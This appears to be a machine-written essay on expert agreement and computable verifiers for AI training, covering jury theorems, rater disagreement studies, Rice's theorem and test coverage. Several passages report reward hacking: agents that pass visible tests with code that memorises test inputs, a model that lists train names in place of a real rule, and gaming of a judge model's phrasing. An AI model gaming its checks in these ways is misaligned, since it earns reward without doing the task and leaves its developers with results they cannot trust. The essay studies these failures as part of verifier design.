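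Experts could hardly have learned from practical experience that they might be wrong about 3-SAT. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that even the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms. So on any puzzle a computer could store, 3-SAT looks as hard under this algorithm as it would if the hypothesis were true.

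### Open questions and checked proofs

The theorists who believed the hypothesis were estimating the answer to an open question, and some were far from certain. Seto's *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* reproduces a table of personal estimates by the complexity theorist Ryan Williams, who gave the hypothesis a 70% chance of being true and a stronger version 25%.

Williams also gave P ≠ NP an 80% chance, which left 20% for P = NP. Fortnow, writing in Computational Complexity (2018), considered the 20% figure nearly 20 percentage points too high. A yes-or-no poll on P ≠ NP would have recorded the two as agreeing, even though Williams was fairly confident and Fortnow was almost certain.

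Agreement on a checked proof rests instead on steps that anyone can inspect, and two experts who disagree can look for the exact line they dispute. When Lean has checked the steps, people mainly have to judge whether the formal theorem matches the intended claim, as Gasarch points out in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026). Szeider examined this for OpenAI's proof and found that the formal statement was correct. Its bound is slightly weaker than the written paper's but still refutes the hypothesis.

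So the agreement that the hypothesis is false deserves far more confidence than the earlier agreement that it was true, even where the same people took part in both. A percentage or a kappa would not reveal this difference, so to interpret either one we also need to know what the judges examined before giving their verdicts.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Extra judges add more evidence when their mistakes are independent. The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published the classic result, the jury theorem, in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, only one of them correct, and each judge independently has the same probability p of choosing the correct one. As the panel grows, the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1 if p is above one half and falls towards 0 if p is below one half.

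Judges are independent here only if knowing that one is wrong about an output does not make it more likely that another is wrong about it too. Judges who never confer can still fail this condition. Suppose that a shared influence, such as a textbook, leads every judge to the same verdict on half of all outputs, and that each judge is still right 70% of the time on both halves. The table gives the probability that the majority is right.

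| Number of judges | Independent, each right 70% of the time | Each right 70% of the time, with a shared influence on half the outputs | Independent, each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 74% | 35% |
| 11 | 92% | 81% | 25% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 85% | 2% |

With the shared influence, no panel, however large, can do better than 85%, because extra judges help only on the half of the outputs where their errors are separate.

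Correlated errors weaken unanimous verdicts just as much. Suppose an output is equally likely to be good or bad, and five judges all accept it. Each judge is right 70% of the time, whether the output is good or bad. If their errors are independent, the probability that the output is good is 98.6%. If the other four always repeat the first judge's verdict, the probability is only 70%.

Complexity theorists formed their views on the Exponential Time Hypothesis without copying one another, but they relied on much the same evidence, decades of failed attempts to find an algorithm that would disprove it. If a hundred theorists drew the same conclusion from those failures, their agreement did not amount to a hundred separate pieces of evidence.

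Copies of one AI model have even more in common. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes a statement in Anthropic's paper that other instances of the models that wrote its Lean proof also reviewed it. This doesn't affect Lean's own check, which is independent of any reviewer's opinion. But AI models also compared the Lean proof with the printed one, and every copy that compared them could share a blind spot with the model that wrote them. A second reviewer with different training would add more to that comparison than another copy would.

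The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists. If the tastiness of rhubarb depends on who is eating it, p has no meaning, and a large majority shows only that the taste is common.

### Two experts, two verifiers

Bercovich proposes a more demanding form of agreement as a rough guide to whether a task is well specified. Two experts read the task description, and each writes a verifier. The task passes if both verifiers accept exactly the same outputs.

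Comparing two experts' verifiers is a stricter test of agreement than comparing their verdicts on a sample, because the verifiers cover every possible output, including ones that neither expert imagined. The experts also have to set their standards before they see any outputs, so they can't adjust them as they go. Nobody can try every output, but an investigator can run each verifier on outputs that passed the other. A single output that passes only one verifier shows that the two differ.

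A task might read, "The file orders.csv lists a shop's orders for 2026, with the date and the amount in dollars. Add up the amounts for March and write the total to total.txt as a plain number with two decimal places." One expert's verifier might recalculate the total from the file, while another's might compare the answer with 1840.50, which the expert worked out in advance. Despite their different methods, both verifiers accept 1840.50 and reject every other total, so the task passes. Without the words "as a plain number with two decimal places", one verifier might accept "$1,840.50" and the other reject it.

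Bercovich's example of a task to avoid is "make this game more fun". To verify the result, one expert might ask a hundred people to play the old and new versions, and accept the new one if they play it for longer. Another might ask the same people which version they enjoyed more. A daily bonus that players feel obliged to collect could make them play longer but enjoy the game less, so the new version would pass the first test and fail the second. Both experts have measured something reasonable, and the task description gives no basis for choosing between them.

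Some tasks could fail the two-verifier test even when experts agree. Two editors might agree on which of a hundred paragraphs are clear, yet be unable to write a program that recognises clarity. The test therefore requires both agreement and computability, which suits a benchmark that needs both but makes a failure harder to interpret.

Passing the test of expert agreement also does not guarantee that the verifiers are right. Suppose that in 2025 two complexity theorists each had to write an answer key for the task "State whether the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true." Both would probably have accepted "yes" and rejected "no", so their verifiers would have matched and both would have been wrong. If the task had been "Prove or refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis in Lean", they could have formally stated the hypothesis and its negation and accepted any valid proof of either. That verifier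 would have accepted the refutation even if both theorists had been sure that none existed.

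## When experts disagree, is it error or a difference of standards?

Suppose two psychiatrists judge whether each of 100 chatbot replies to patients is acceptable, and they agree on 70. On the other 30, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may apply different standards. We can't tell which from the 70% figure, because either could produce it.

### Two explanations of 70% agreement

In the error model, every reply has a correct verdict. Each expert finds it with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right with probability p² and both are wrong with probability (1 − p)², so they agree on 70% of replies if

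p² + (1 − p)² = 0.7

This simplifies to 2p² − 2p + 0.3 = 0, which gives p = (1 + √0.4) / 2 ≈ 0.82. (The other solution, 0.18, describes experts who are usually wrong.) So two experts who are each right about 82% of the time will agree on 70% of replies.

In the two-schools model, every expert applies their school's standard without error. Half of all experts belong to one school and half to the other, and the two standards give opposite verdicts on 60% of replies. Two randomly chosen experts come from the same school half the time, and then they agree on every reply. The rest of the time they agree on 40% of replies, so the average agreement rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

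If the error model is right, adding experts and taking the majority verdict brings the labels closer to the truth. Under the two-schools model, the majority on a disputed reply depends on which school has more members on the panel. If the experts accept half the replies, kappa will also be the same under both models, so it doesn't help to choose between them, but other measurements do differ.

| Measurement | Error model | Two-schools model |
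|---|---|---|
| Two experts, picked at random | Agree on 70% | Agree on 70% |
| One expert, judging the same replies twice | Agrees with themselves on 70% | Agrees with themselves on 100% |
| Any particular pair of experts | Agree on about 70% | Agree on either 100% or 40% |
| 100 experts judging one reply | About 82 on the same side | Unanimous on 40% of replies, split about evenly on 60% |

### Evidence that can separate them

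Repeat ratings are the cheapest of these to collect. An expert who contradicts their own earlier verdict on three replies in ten can't be applying a fixed standard to all of them. But consistency doesn't rule out error. A doctor who has learned the wrong maximum dose of a drug will make the same mistake every time.

A larger panel can reveal camps of experts who vote together, but a camp doesn't always reflect a different standard. Experts who learned from the same faulty textbook will also vote together. Even when all the experts share one standard, a hard question can split them evenly because each is close to guessing.

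More information helps with some of these cases. If the investigator gives everyone the patient's history and each expert's accuracy rises from 82% to 95%, agreement rises from 70% to just over 90%. Members of the two schools would still disagree as before, unless something in the history mattered to their standards.

Discussion can correct simple mistakes, such as overlooking a crisis line at the end of a reply, but it can also make experts defer to a confident colleague. To tell which happened, an investigator can compare the revised verdicts with those of experts who weren't in the discussion.

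The most direct way to tell is to ask experts for their reasons and what would change their minds. Suppose a psychiatrist rejects a reply as too cold. If they would accept it after learning that patients who received such replies went on to seek help, their judgment was based on a prediction, which may be wrong. If they would still reject it, they are applying a standard. People can invent reasons afterwards, so their answers are more convincing when they fit a pattern in the ratings.

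### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, combined ratings with interviews of this kind. They wrote 90 messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, addiction and ADHD, and had four language models reply to each one: GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together going through the rating scales and discussing practice ratings. They then scored all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written each one.

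By a common convention, an intraclass correlation below 0.40 is poor. All eight factors fell below that.

| Factor | Intraclass correlation | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 |
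| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 |

With all the factors pooled, the correlation was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in scores came from differences between the replies. Psychiatrists also sometimes disagree about patients they have met. Field trials of the DSM-5, the profession's diagnostic manual, found kappas between 0.20 and 0.78, depending on the diagnosis.

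The experts disagreed especially widely about suicide and self-harm. For replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, their scores differed from the panel's mean by an average of 0.598 points, compared with 0.461 for replies about ADHD. Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the category with the most disagreement, although their figure for replies that might reinforce hallucinations is slightly higher, at 0.602. The gap between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale.

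In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Expert A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and gave the highest scores overall. Expert B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, because someone who gets a safe but cold answer may close the chat and not try again. Expert C looked for attention to the user's culture and circumstances, and gave the lowest scores.

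Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects coherent clinical outlooks, not measurement error. They doubt that more calibration or adjudication would resolve it, for three reasons. Prolonged discussion might only produce conformity, the psychiatrists would have to abandon their clinical philosophies, and adjudication presupposes a correct answer. As Expert B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." The third reason assumes that there is no correct answer, which the ratings were supposed to help establish, but the other two are worth checking against what the psychiatrists did.

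### How much was a difference of standards?

The best evidence that experts hold different standards comes from their scores on the boundaries factor, which covers how clearly a reply states the AI's limits and recommends professional help. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 because, for C, a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Expert A thought it enough for a reply to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Both rules are clear, and Expert C applied C's own consistently.

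Part of the gap may still come from the wording of the scale. A 2 means "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", while a 4 requires a clear statement of the AI's role and a recommendation of professional care where warranted. A reply that recommends a therapist, diagnoses nothing and never mentions being an AI fits half of each description. Asking separately about the disclaimer and overstepping would probably have brought A and C closer together, though they could still disagree about how much a missing disclaimer matters.

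Averaging doesn't settle that disagreement. If A gives a reply 4 and C gives it 2, the average is 3. On this scale, a 3 means that the reply has a partial disclaimer but is still mildly over-directive, which neither psychiatrist thinks.

A constant difference in strictness can make alpha negative, so the value of −0.203 doesn't show that the psychiatrists ranked the replies in opposite orders. If one judge gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 2, alpha would be about −1, even though neither had ranked any reply above another. The intraclass correlation for boundaries was slightly positive, so the scores did rise and fall together a little. Jafari and colleagues note that when A gave a 4, C gave a 2 in 96% of cases, but that is only slightly above the 92% of all cases in which C gave a 2.

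The harm scores fit less well with the idea that each expert had a coherent outlook. Expert C gave the highest average scores for severity and likelihood of harm, 4.73 and 4.78. Jafari and colleagues' rubric defines a 5 as no foreseeable harm, yet they take these scores to mean that C considered the replies the most harmful, which would match C's strictness elsewhere. If C followed the rubric, the strictest judge on boundaries thought the replies almost harmless. If C read the scale backwards, some of the measured disagreement about harm comes from that mistake. Either way, these scores don't support the idea that C was a consistently severe judge.

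Missing information could account for more of the disagreement. The psychiatrists saw one message and one reply, with no patient history or later conversation. Expert B said that raters have to imagine the person receiving the reply, and that two raters might imagine different people. A reply that suits a patient with a supportive family may be dangerous for someone who is isolated, so both raters could be right about the patient they had in mind. Giving all raters the same detailed history would show how much of the disagreement comes from missing information.

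The experts' outlooks include factual beliefs. For example, Expert B believes that cold replies drive people away, and a trial that followed users over time could test this. Expert A mentioned that psychiatrists are only 54% accurate at predicting suicide risk. When predictions are that poor, ordinary error could cause a lot of disagreement about how dangerous a reply is, particularly on suicide.

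There were only three raters, one for each outlook, so the ratings can't show whether C's strictness is typical of culturally oriented psychiatrists or peculiar to C. Each psychiatrist also rated each reply only once, so nobody knows how often they would have contradicted themselves. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and recommend asking raters to declare their clinical framework before they begin. Doing this with several psychiatrists from each framework would test the two-schools model. If the model is right, raters who share a framework should agree with one another much more than with everybody else.

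### Experts checked against known answers

Error is much easier to identify when the investigator already knows some of the answers. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *DeepFact* to study how well experts check the long research reports that AI systems compile from many sources. They recruited PhD-level specialists in fields such as control theory, public health and education. Each specialist proposed six research questions in an area where they had published, received an AI-written report on each, and chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking.

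The specialists then judged 40 claims sampled from each of those reports. A quarter of the items they saw were hidden tests. To make a false claim, the researchers altered a genuine sentence, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping an important qualification. For true claims, they chose narrow statements with a citation, and both a language model and a person confirmed that the source supported them. The specialists knew about the hidden tests and that full payment depended on passing them.

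The experts got 60.8% of the hidden claims right. There were four false claims for every true one, so someone who believed every claim would have scored 20%, and someone who rejected them all would have scored 80%, assuming that any form of rejection counted as correct. The experts evidently missed many planted errors. Their accuracy might be higher on a report with fewer errors.

Under the error model, two judges who are each right 60.8% of the time on yes-or-no questions agree on about 52% of them, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. An investigator who measured only agreement might conclude that the claims were a matter of opinion, even though each had a definite answer.

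Huang and colleagues went on to repair the labels with a procedure they call audit-then-score:

1. An AI fact-checker gives its own verdict on each claim in the benchmark.
2. Where its verdict differs from the existing label, it submits evidence and a written argument.
3. An auditor, who may be a human expert, compares this with the argument for the existing label and changes the label if the new case is stronger.
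4. Only then does the fact-checker receive a score, against the revised labels.

Over four rounds, with increasingly capable fact-checkers, the experts' accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 90.9%. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, a shorter account of the same work, attributes the rise to a change in the experts' job. At first they had to work alone to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a judgement, which could take hours for one claim. As auditors, they could concentrate on comparing two concrete cases.

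The experts improved with AI help, which doesn't show that they became better at checking claims by themselves. Some may have deferred to the fact-checker. That would be a serious worry if the only evidence were that everyone now agreed, but their accuracy also rose when measured against answers fixed in advance. Only the hidden claims had such answers, though. On the others, a persuasive but wrong argument from the fact-checker could lead an auditor to make a good label worse, and the benchmark would then count the same mistake as correct.

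These results clearly point to error rather than differing standards, partly because the researchers chose hidden claims with definite answers. A similar audit could help psychiatrists who had overlooked a sentence in a reply, but it couldn't settle whether an AI must always include a disclaimer, because that question doesn't depend on what the reply contains.

### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

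Disagreements about research proposals are harder to classify, because many are about facts but nobody has an answer key. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 AI safety research proposals in response to 45 questions, and recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field.

Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, to avoid counting agreement that came from the discussion. The table shows how often these preferences matched for proposals that answered the same question.

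| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, about as often as they would by chance. If each pair of proposals had a correct verdict and the researchers' errors were independent, that rate would mean each researcher was right about 62% of the time, close to the accuracy of the unassisted experts in *DeepFact*. The same rate would also fit a field where researchers had almost unrelated standards.

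Discussion alone didn't improve agreement with outsiders, which was slightly lower afterwards. Agreement was clearly above chance only for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence, which made up 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion. The numbers are small, so even the rise from 59% to 68% within that group could be luck.

Recordings of the discussions give more direct evidence about the causes. Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort the disagreements into categories.

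| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights for importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answers the question | 5% |
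| Other | 19% |

Misreading, confusing text and ignorance of earlier work account for 32%, and more care or better information should remove most of those disagreements. Disagreements that came from different expectations are also about facts, such as whether the technique will generalise, though it might take months of work to find out. Only the 21% that came from different weights looks like a difference of standards, and part of that may be factual too, because a project's tractability depends on what happens when somebody tries it.

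On these figures, error and missing knowledge caused more of the disagreement than differing standards did, so it is a little strange that discussion didn't raise agreement overall. The researchers may have had too little time. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE: Can AI Models Judge AI Safety Research Proposals?* calculated that reading and discussion together took about ten minutes per proposal, which is enough to notice a misreading but hardly enough to settle whether a technique will work.

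### What filtering does to the claim that experts agree

To make a benchmark from these scores, Baig and colleagues kept only comparisons where a researcher had strong confidence after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They included comparisons between proposals that answered different questions, and allowed each proposal to appear in at most ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, each labeled with one researcher's preference.

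They estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. Often no outsider had scored both proposals in a pair, so they randomly drew a score for each proposal from the researchers in the other discussion pair and checked which was higher, ignoring ties. Agreement was 83% when they used only proposal pairs where a single outsider had scored both, but only 50 of the 92 pairs met that condition.

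Expert agreement rose from 53% to 77% after discussion and filtering, mostly because the researchers were asked about different pairs, not because they came to share more opinions. Suppose one proposal is plainly better in 20% of pairs, and researchers agree on 90% of those pairs but only half of the rest. Overall agreement is then 58%. If a filter keeps exactly the plain cases, agreement rises to 90% without anyone changing their mind.

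The filter uses one researcher's confidence and scores, regardless of whether the outsiders agreed, so it isn't circular, and the 77% could have turned out much lower. But Baig and colleagues justified the thresholds by showing that they raised agreement in the same data, which may make the estimate somewhat too high. They also think that differences in how researchers use the five-point scale make the estimate slightly too low.

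The success of the score filter doesn't settle why the researchers disagreed about the other pairs. If they were making errors, large gaps in score should mark the cases where a small error couldn't reverse the preference, but if they had different standards, large gaps might mark the cases where one proposal was better by everyone's standard, as Milton is better than Ogilby. The confidence filter is slightly more informative. If rival schools were the main cause, filtering for strong confidence shouldn't help much, because a committed member of one school could be very confident about a proposal that the other school dislikes. It did seem to help, which is weak evidence of error.

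Dropping the unclear pairs makes sense for a benchmark, because a label that other experts reject half the time can't be used to distinguish good judges from bad ones. But the result supports only the claim that experienced researchers often recognise the better proposal when one such researcher is confident and sees a large difference. Someone deciding between two promising proposals is more likely to face a pair that the filter would have removed.

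When a model disagrees with the researchers, it too may be making an error or applying a different standard. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and most others were near the 50% expected from guessing. This was partly because models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its original question, although both they and the researchers had been told not to focus on that. On 18 pairs of proposals written for the same question, hiding the question improved the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points. So at least some of their apparent lack of judgement came from applying a different standard.

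The human figure also comes from people who had discussed the proposals with a colleague, which the models had not done. One of the *TASTE* researchers agreed on LessWrong that it would be fairer to say models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) avoids relying on human preferences by measuring how efficiently a model's choice of experiments leads to results.

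## Can a program compute the verdict?

Training needs far more verdicts than a panel of experts could give, so a program has to supply them. A task passes the test of computability if some program could return the correct verdict every time. Since the 1930s, mathematicians have studied which properties a program can recognise, and their results apply directly to verifiers.

### Decidable and semi-decidable properties

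A prompt x and an output y are finite strings of characters, so a program can take them as input. A predicate is a yes-or-no property of the pair, such as "y is the product that x asks for". The predicate is computable, or decidable, if some program stops on every pair and returns 1 when the property holds and 0 when it doesn't.

A property is semi-decidable if some program stops and returns 1 whenever the property holds, but may run forever when it doesn't. Every decidable property is also semi-decidable. A property is undecidable if no program decides it, though some undecidable properties are semi-decidable.

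Each line of a formal proof must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by one of a fixed list of rules. A program can check the lines one at a time, and it always finishes because there are finitely many of them. So it is decidable whether y is a valid proof of statement x.

Now suppose the question is whether statement x has any proof. A program can generate every possible string in order of length and run the proof checker on each. If a proof exists, the program eventually finds it and stops. If none exists, the search never ends, and someone who has waited a year can't tell whether there is no proof or the proof is longer than the strings tried so far. In any consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, no program can answer the question correctly for every x, so "x has a proof" is only semi-decidable.

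### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The best-known undecidable property is whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Suppose a program H could always determine this. Then someone could write a program D that takes the text of any program p, uses H to predict whether p stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H predicts that it stops, and stops if H predicts that it runs forever. H is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist.

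Many other properties are undecidable because a program that decided them could also solve the halting problem. Take "this program returns 0 on every input", and suppose a program Z could decide it. To find out whether a program a stops on an input i, write a new program t that does the following with any input:

1. Run a on i, ignoring t's own input.
2. Return 0.

If a stops on i, t reaches the second step and returns 0 on every input. If a runs forever on i, t never returns anything. Z's verdict on t therefore reveals whether a stops on i. Since no program can work that out in general, Z can't exist. The possibility that t runs forever doesn't matter, because Z receives only the text of t and nobody has to run it.

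This property isn't even semi-decidable. We can write another program s that takes a number n, runs a on i for n steps, and returns 1 if a has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. Then s returns 0 on every input exactly when a runs forever on i. So a program that could confirm "returns 0 on every input" whenever it was true could also confirm that a runs forever on i. Running that program alongside a on i would solve the halting problem, because one of the two would always stop.

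| Property | If it holds | If it doesn't hold |
|---|---|---|
| This text is a valid formal proof of this statement | A program can always confirm it | A program can always rule it out |
| This statement has a formal proof | A program can always confirm it | The search may never end |
| This program stops on this input | A program can always confirm it | The run may never end |
| This program returns 0 on every input | No program can always confirm it | No program can always rule it out |

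Henry Gordon Rice generalised the argument in a 1951 doctoral dissertation. By Rice's theorem, every property of a program's behaviour is undecidable unless all programs have it or none do. The proof uses the same construction but changes the second step, for example by making t run a on i and then sort its input. Since t sorts correctly only if a halts on i, a program that could recognise correct sorting programs would solve the halting problem.

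Rice's theorem covers what a program does, not how its text looks. A property of the text, such as containing no loops, can be decidable. The theorem rules out a single verifier that gives the right verdict on every program, but some individual programs can still be proved correct. For example, a program whose only instruction is "return 0" returns 0 on every input. A task can avoid the difficulty by requiring a formal proof of correctness with each program, or by allowing only a restricted programming language in which the property is decidable.

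### Single questions and families of questions

Only infinite families of questions can be undecidable. For any single yes-or-no question, either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer. This is true even of "Does P equal NP?", though nobody yet knows which program is correct.

The same reasoning extends to any finite list of questions, because a program can store all the answers in a table. Real language models have a maximum output length, so a finite set of prompts allows only finitely many pairs of prompt and output, and a table could in theory hold the correct verdict on each. If outputs are 100 pieces of text long and each piece is one of 50,000 possibilities, the table would need about 10^470 rows, and whoever filled it in would have to know every verdict already.

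For a training task, someone must be able to write a suitable program without knowing all the verdicts in advance, and the program must finish in the time available. It isn't enough for the program to exist in the mathematical sense.

### Decidable checks that take too long

A function that adds two 64-bit whole numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, or about 3 × 10^38. If each run has a time limit, a verifier could decide whether the function is correct by testing every input, but this would take about 10^22 years at a billion inputs per second. Majumdar similarly argues in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that working out an output may be intractable even when the prompt fully determines it.

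Extra information can make a slow check fast. Kim observes in *Rethinking Verifiability* that checking a bare answer to a competition mathematics problem is almost as hard as solving the problem, unless the verifier has the answer key. With the key, the verifier only has to compare two expressions. Some problems don't need a key. The sudoku verifier in *RLVE* (2025), a collection of automatically checked training tasks, tests whether the completed grid obeys the rules, so it can accept any valid solution.

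### What a finite set of tests shows

Tests avoid both Rice's theorem and the 10^22 years by checking less. "Returns the right answer on these 100 inputs, within a second each" is decidable because a verifier can run the program 100 times. How often a faulty program passes depends on how many inputs it gets wrong.

Suppose a program gives the wrong answer on a share ε of inputs, and the verifier picks n inputs at random. The program passes every test with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ.

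| Share of inputs the program gets wrong | Chance of passing 100 tests | Chance of passing 459 tests | Tests needed to cut the chance to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | almost 0 | 44 |
| 1% | 37% | 1% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 63% | 4,603 |
| 0.0001% | 99.99% | 99.95% | about 4.6 million |

For small error rates, the number in the last column is about 4.6/ε, so a fault that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many tests to find.

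The share of passing programs that are correct depends on how many faulty programs the model writes, as well as on how likely each one is to pass. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 10 are correct and 90 are wrong on 1% of inputs. After 100 random tests each, all 10 correct programs pass, but so do about 33 faulty ones, so roughly three-quarters of the rewards go to faulty programs. With 459 tests each, a faulty program has about a 1% chance of passing, so only about one passes, and a little over 90% of the passing programs are correct, rather than 99%.

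This arithmetic assumes that the program doesn't depend on which inputs the verifier chose. Training repeatedly against the same tests undermines that assumption, because each update makes whatever passed more likely and doesn't penalize mistakes on other inputs. In the extreme case, a program stores the 100 expected answers and returns 0 for everything else. It always passes all 100 tests, however many other inputs it gets wrong. Drawing new tests for every program would catch it if the inputs were varied enough.

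Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, studied a similar effect in AI agents that write large programs. The agents weren't being trained, but they kept revising their code against visible tests, which also selects for whatever passes. The 30 tasks ranged from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests covered each feature separately, and hidden tests combined them. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often did much worse on the hidden ones. For Claude Code, the gap was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points. The worst cases included a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

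Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, or earning the reward without doing the intended task. This probably overstates the amount of hacking, because an agent can try to make the features work together and fail. *Countdown-Code* (2026), another study of coding models, uses a narrower definition, counting only programs that copy values from the visible tests or return hard-coded answers. The cause makes little difference when judging the visible tests as a verifier, because they accepted faulty programs either way.

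A better verifier can keep a model from learning a shortcut. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, trained two copies of a model on puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains, labels them eastbound or westbound, and asks for a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". One copy's verifier checked only that the rule gave the right labels, and during training that copy increasingly listed the eastbound trains by name. The other copy's verifier renamed the trains before checking, so a list of names failed but a real rule still worked, and that copy didn't learn the shortcut.

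### Isn't a judge model a program?

Both of those verifiers were programs, but only one rewarded the intended behaviour. This difference matters for the main objection to the test of computability, which is that every task passes if any program's verdict counts as computable. A judge model is also a program that takes a prompt and an output and returns a verdict, and it can grade both jokes and sums.

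A judge model with fixed settings can be fully deterministic, so the fact that judge models can give different answers to the same question doesn't disqualify them as programs. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a model received the same prompt 1,000 times and was told to choose the most probable next piece of text every time. This should have removed all randomness, but the model gave 80 different responses. The server was processing the prompt together with other requests, and the number of requests affected the order in which it added numbers, which changed the rounding errors. When the researchers made the calculations independent of the number of requests, all 1,000 responses were identical, though the system ran more slowly.

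The objection is right that every task has some computable score, but the test requires the program's verdict V(x, y) to equal the correct verdict v(x, y) for every prompt x and output y. For example, a rule that accepts a joke if it has an even number of characters is computable, but it doesn't check whether the joke is funny. Majumdar's result shows that no program can meet this requirement for a task with a subjective gap. A judge model might meet it for other tasks, but we can't conclude that it does just because it is a program.

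Judge models fail in several known ways. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) compared GPT-4o as a judge with simple rule-based checks on instructions such as including a keyword or avoiding commas, and found that GPT-4o inflated the scores. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a judge model did well on questions in chemistry and physics, but its accuracy fell to near chance on a harder exam where it lacked the necessary knowledge. Better models will make fewer of these errors, but optimising against a judge can still bring out those that remain. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic process for improving AI agents found a change that matched the judge's phrasing and raised the score without adding anything of substance.

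A developer could make the match perfect by changing the task to "write a joke that this judge model accepts", but that replaces the criterion, just as naming Maria did.

A developer also can't rely on the training record to reveal a mismatch. Suppose that during training the share of outputs a verifier accepts rises from 50% to 80%, while the share of accepted outputs that are wrong rises from 10% to 50%. The average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.8, but the share of outputs that are correct falls from 45% to 40%. The recorded prompts, outputs and rewards would be the same if every accepted output were correct. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, use this fact to prove that no monitoring program can detect wrongly accepted outputs from the record alone. The program also needs independent information about correctness, such as an audit of a sample.

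In practice, people usually have some of that information. Anyone who reads the code of a "compiler" that only returns stored answers can see that it isn't a compiler. The proof excludes this kind of knowledge, so it shows only that more data from the same verifier won't expose wrongly accepted outputs. People may still be able to detect them in other ways.

### "More than 400 words" and "in a funny tone"

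IFEval, a benchmark from Google researchers, shows how a computable check can cover one part of a request and miss another. Zhou, Lu and colleagues introduced it in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) to measure how well models follow instructions without relying on human raters or judge models. They noted that the standard for "write with a funny tone" is unclear, and included only instructions that a simple program can check, such as "write in more than 400 words". The benchmark has 541 prompts, each containing one or more of 25 types of instruction.

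Even these instructions have awkward cases. A program that counts words needs a rule for whether "well-known" is one word or two. Different rules will give different verdicts on some responses close to 400 words, but all will accept a response of 600. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". A program that compares characters would reject the right sentence if the model had put it in bold.

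They therefore reported two scores. For the strict score, the program checks the response as written. For the loose score, a response also passes if it meets the instruction after the program removes formatting marks, the first line, the last line or some combination of these. The bold postscript then passes, but so can a response that is over a word limit, because removing the first line makes it shorter. GPT-4 followed every instruction in 77% of prompts on the strict score and 79% on the loose one, so the choice of score made little difference overall.

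One IFEval prompt asks for a funny name for a new time zone and tells the model to repeat the request word for word before answering. A program can check the repetition, and could also check that the name includes the word "time", as the prompt requires. Neither check tests whether a name like "Timey-Wimey 5:28" is funny, though GPT-4 or a person might have an opinion.

The gap matters more when a developer uses the same checks for training. *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, describes a reward of 1 if the response follows every checkable instruction and 0 otherwise. One of its examples asks for tips on managing stress in a pandemic, with at least three bullet points and fewer than 100 words. The verifier checks only the bullet points and the length, so three short bullet points of nonsense would earn the full reward. A developer who also wants good advice has to combine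 this reward with something else.

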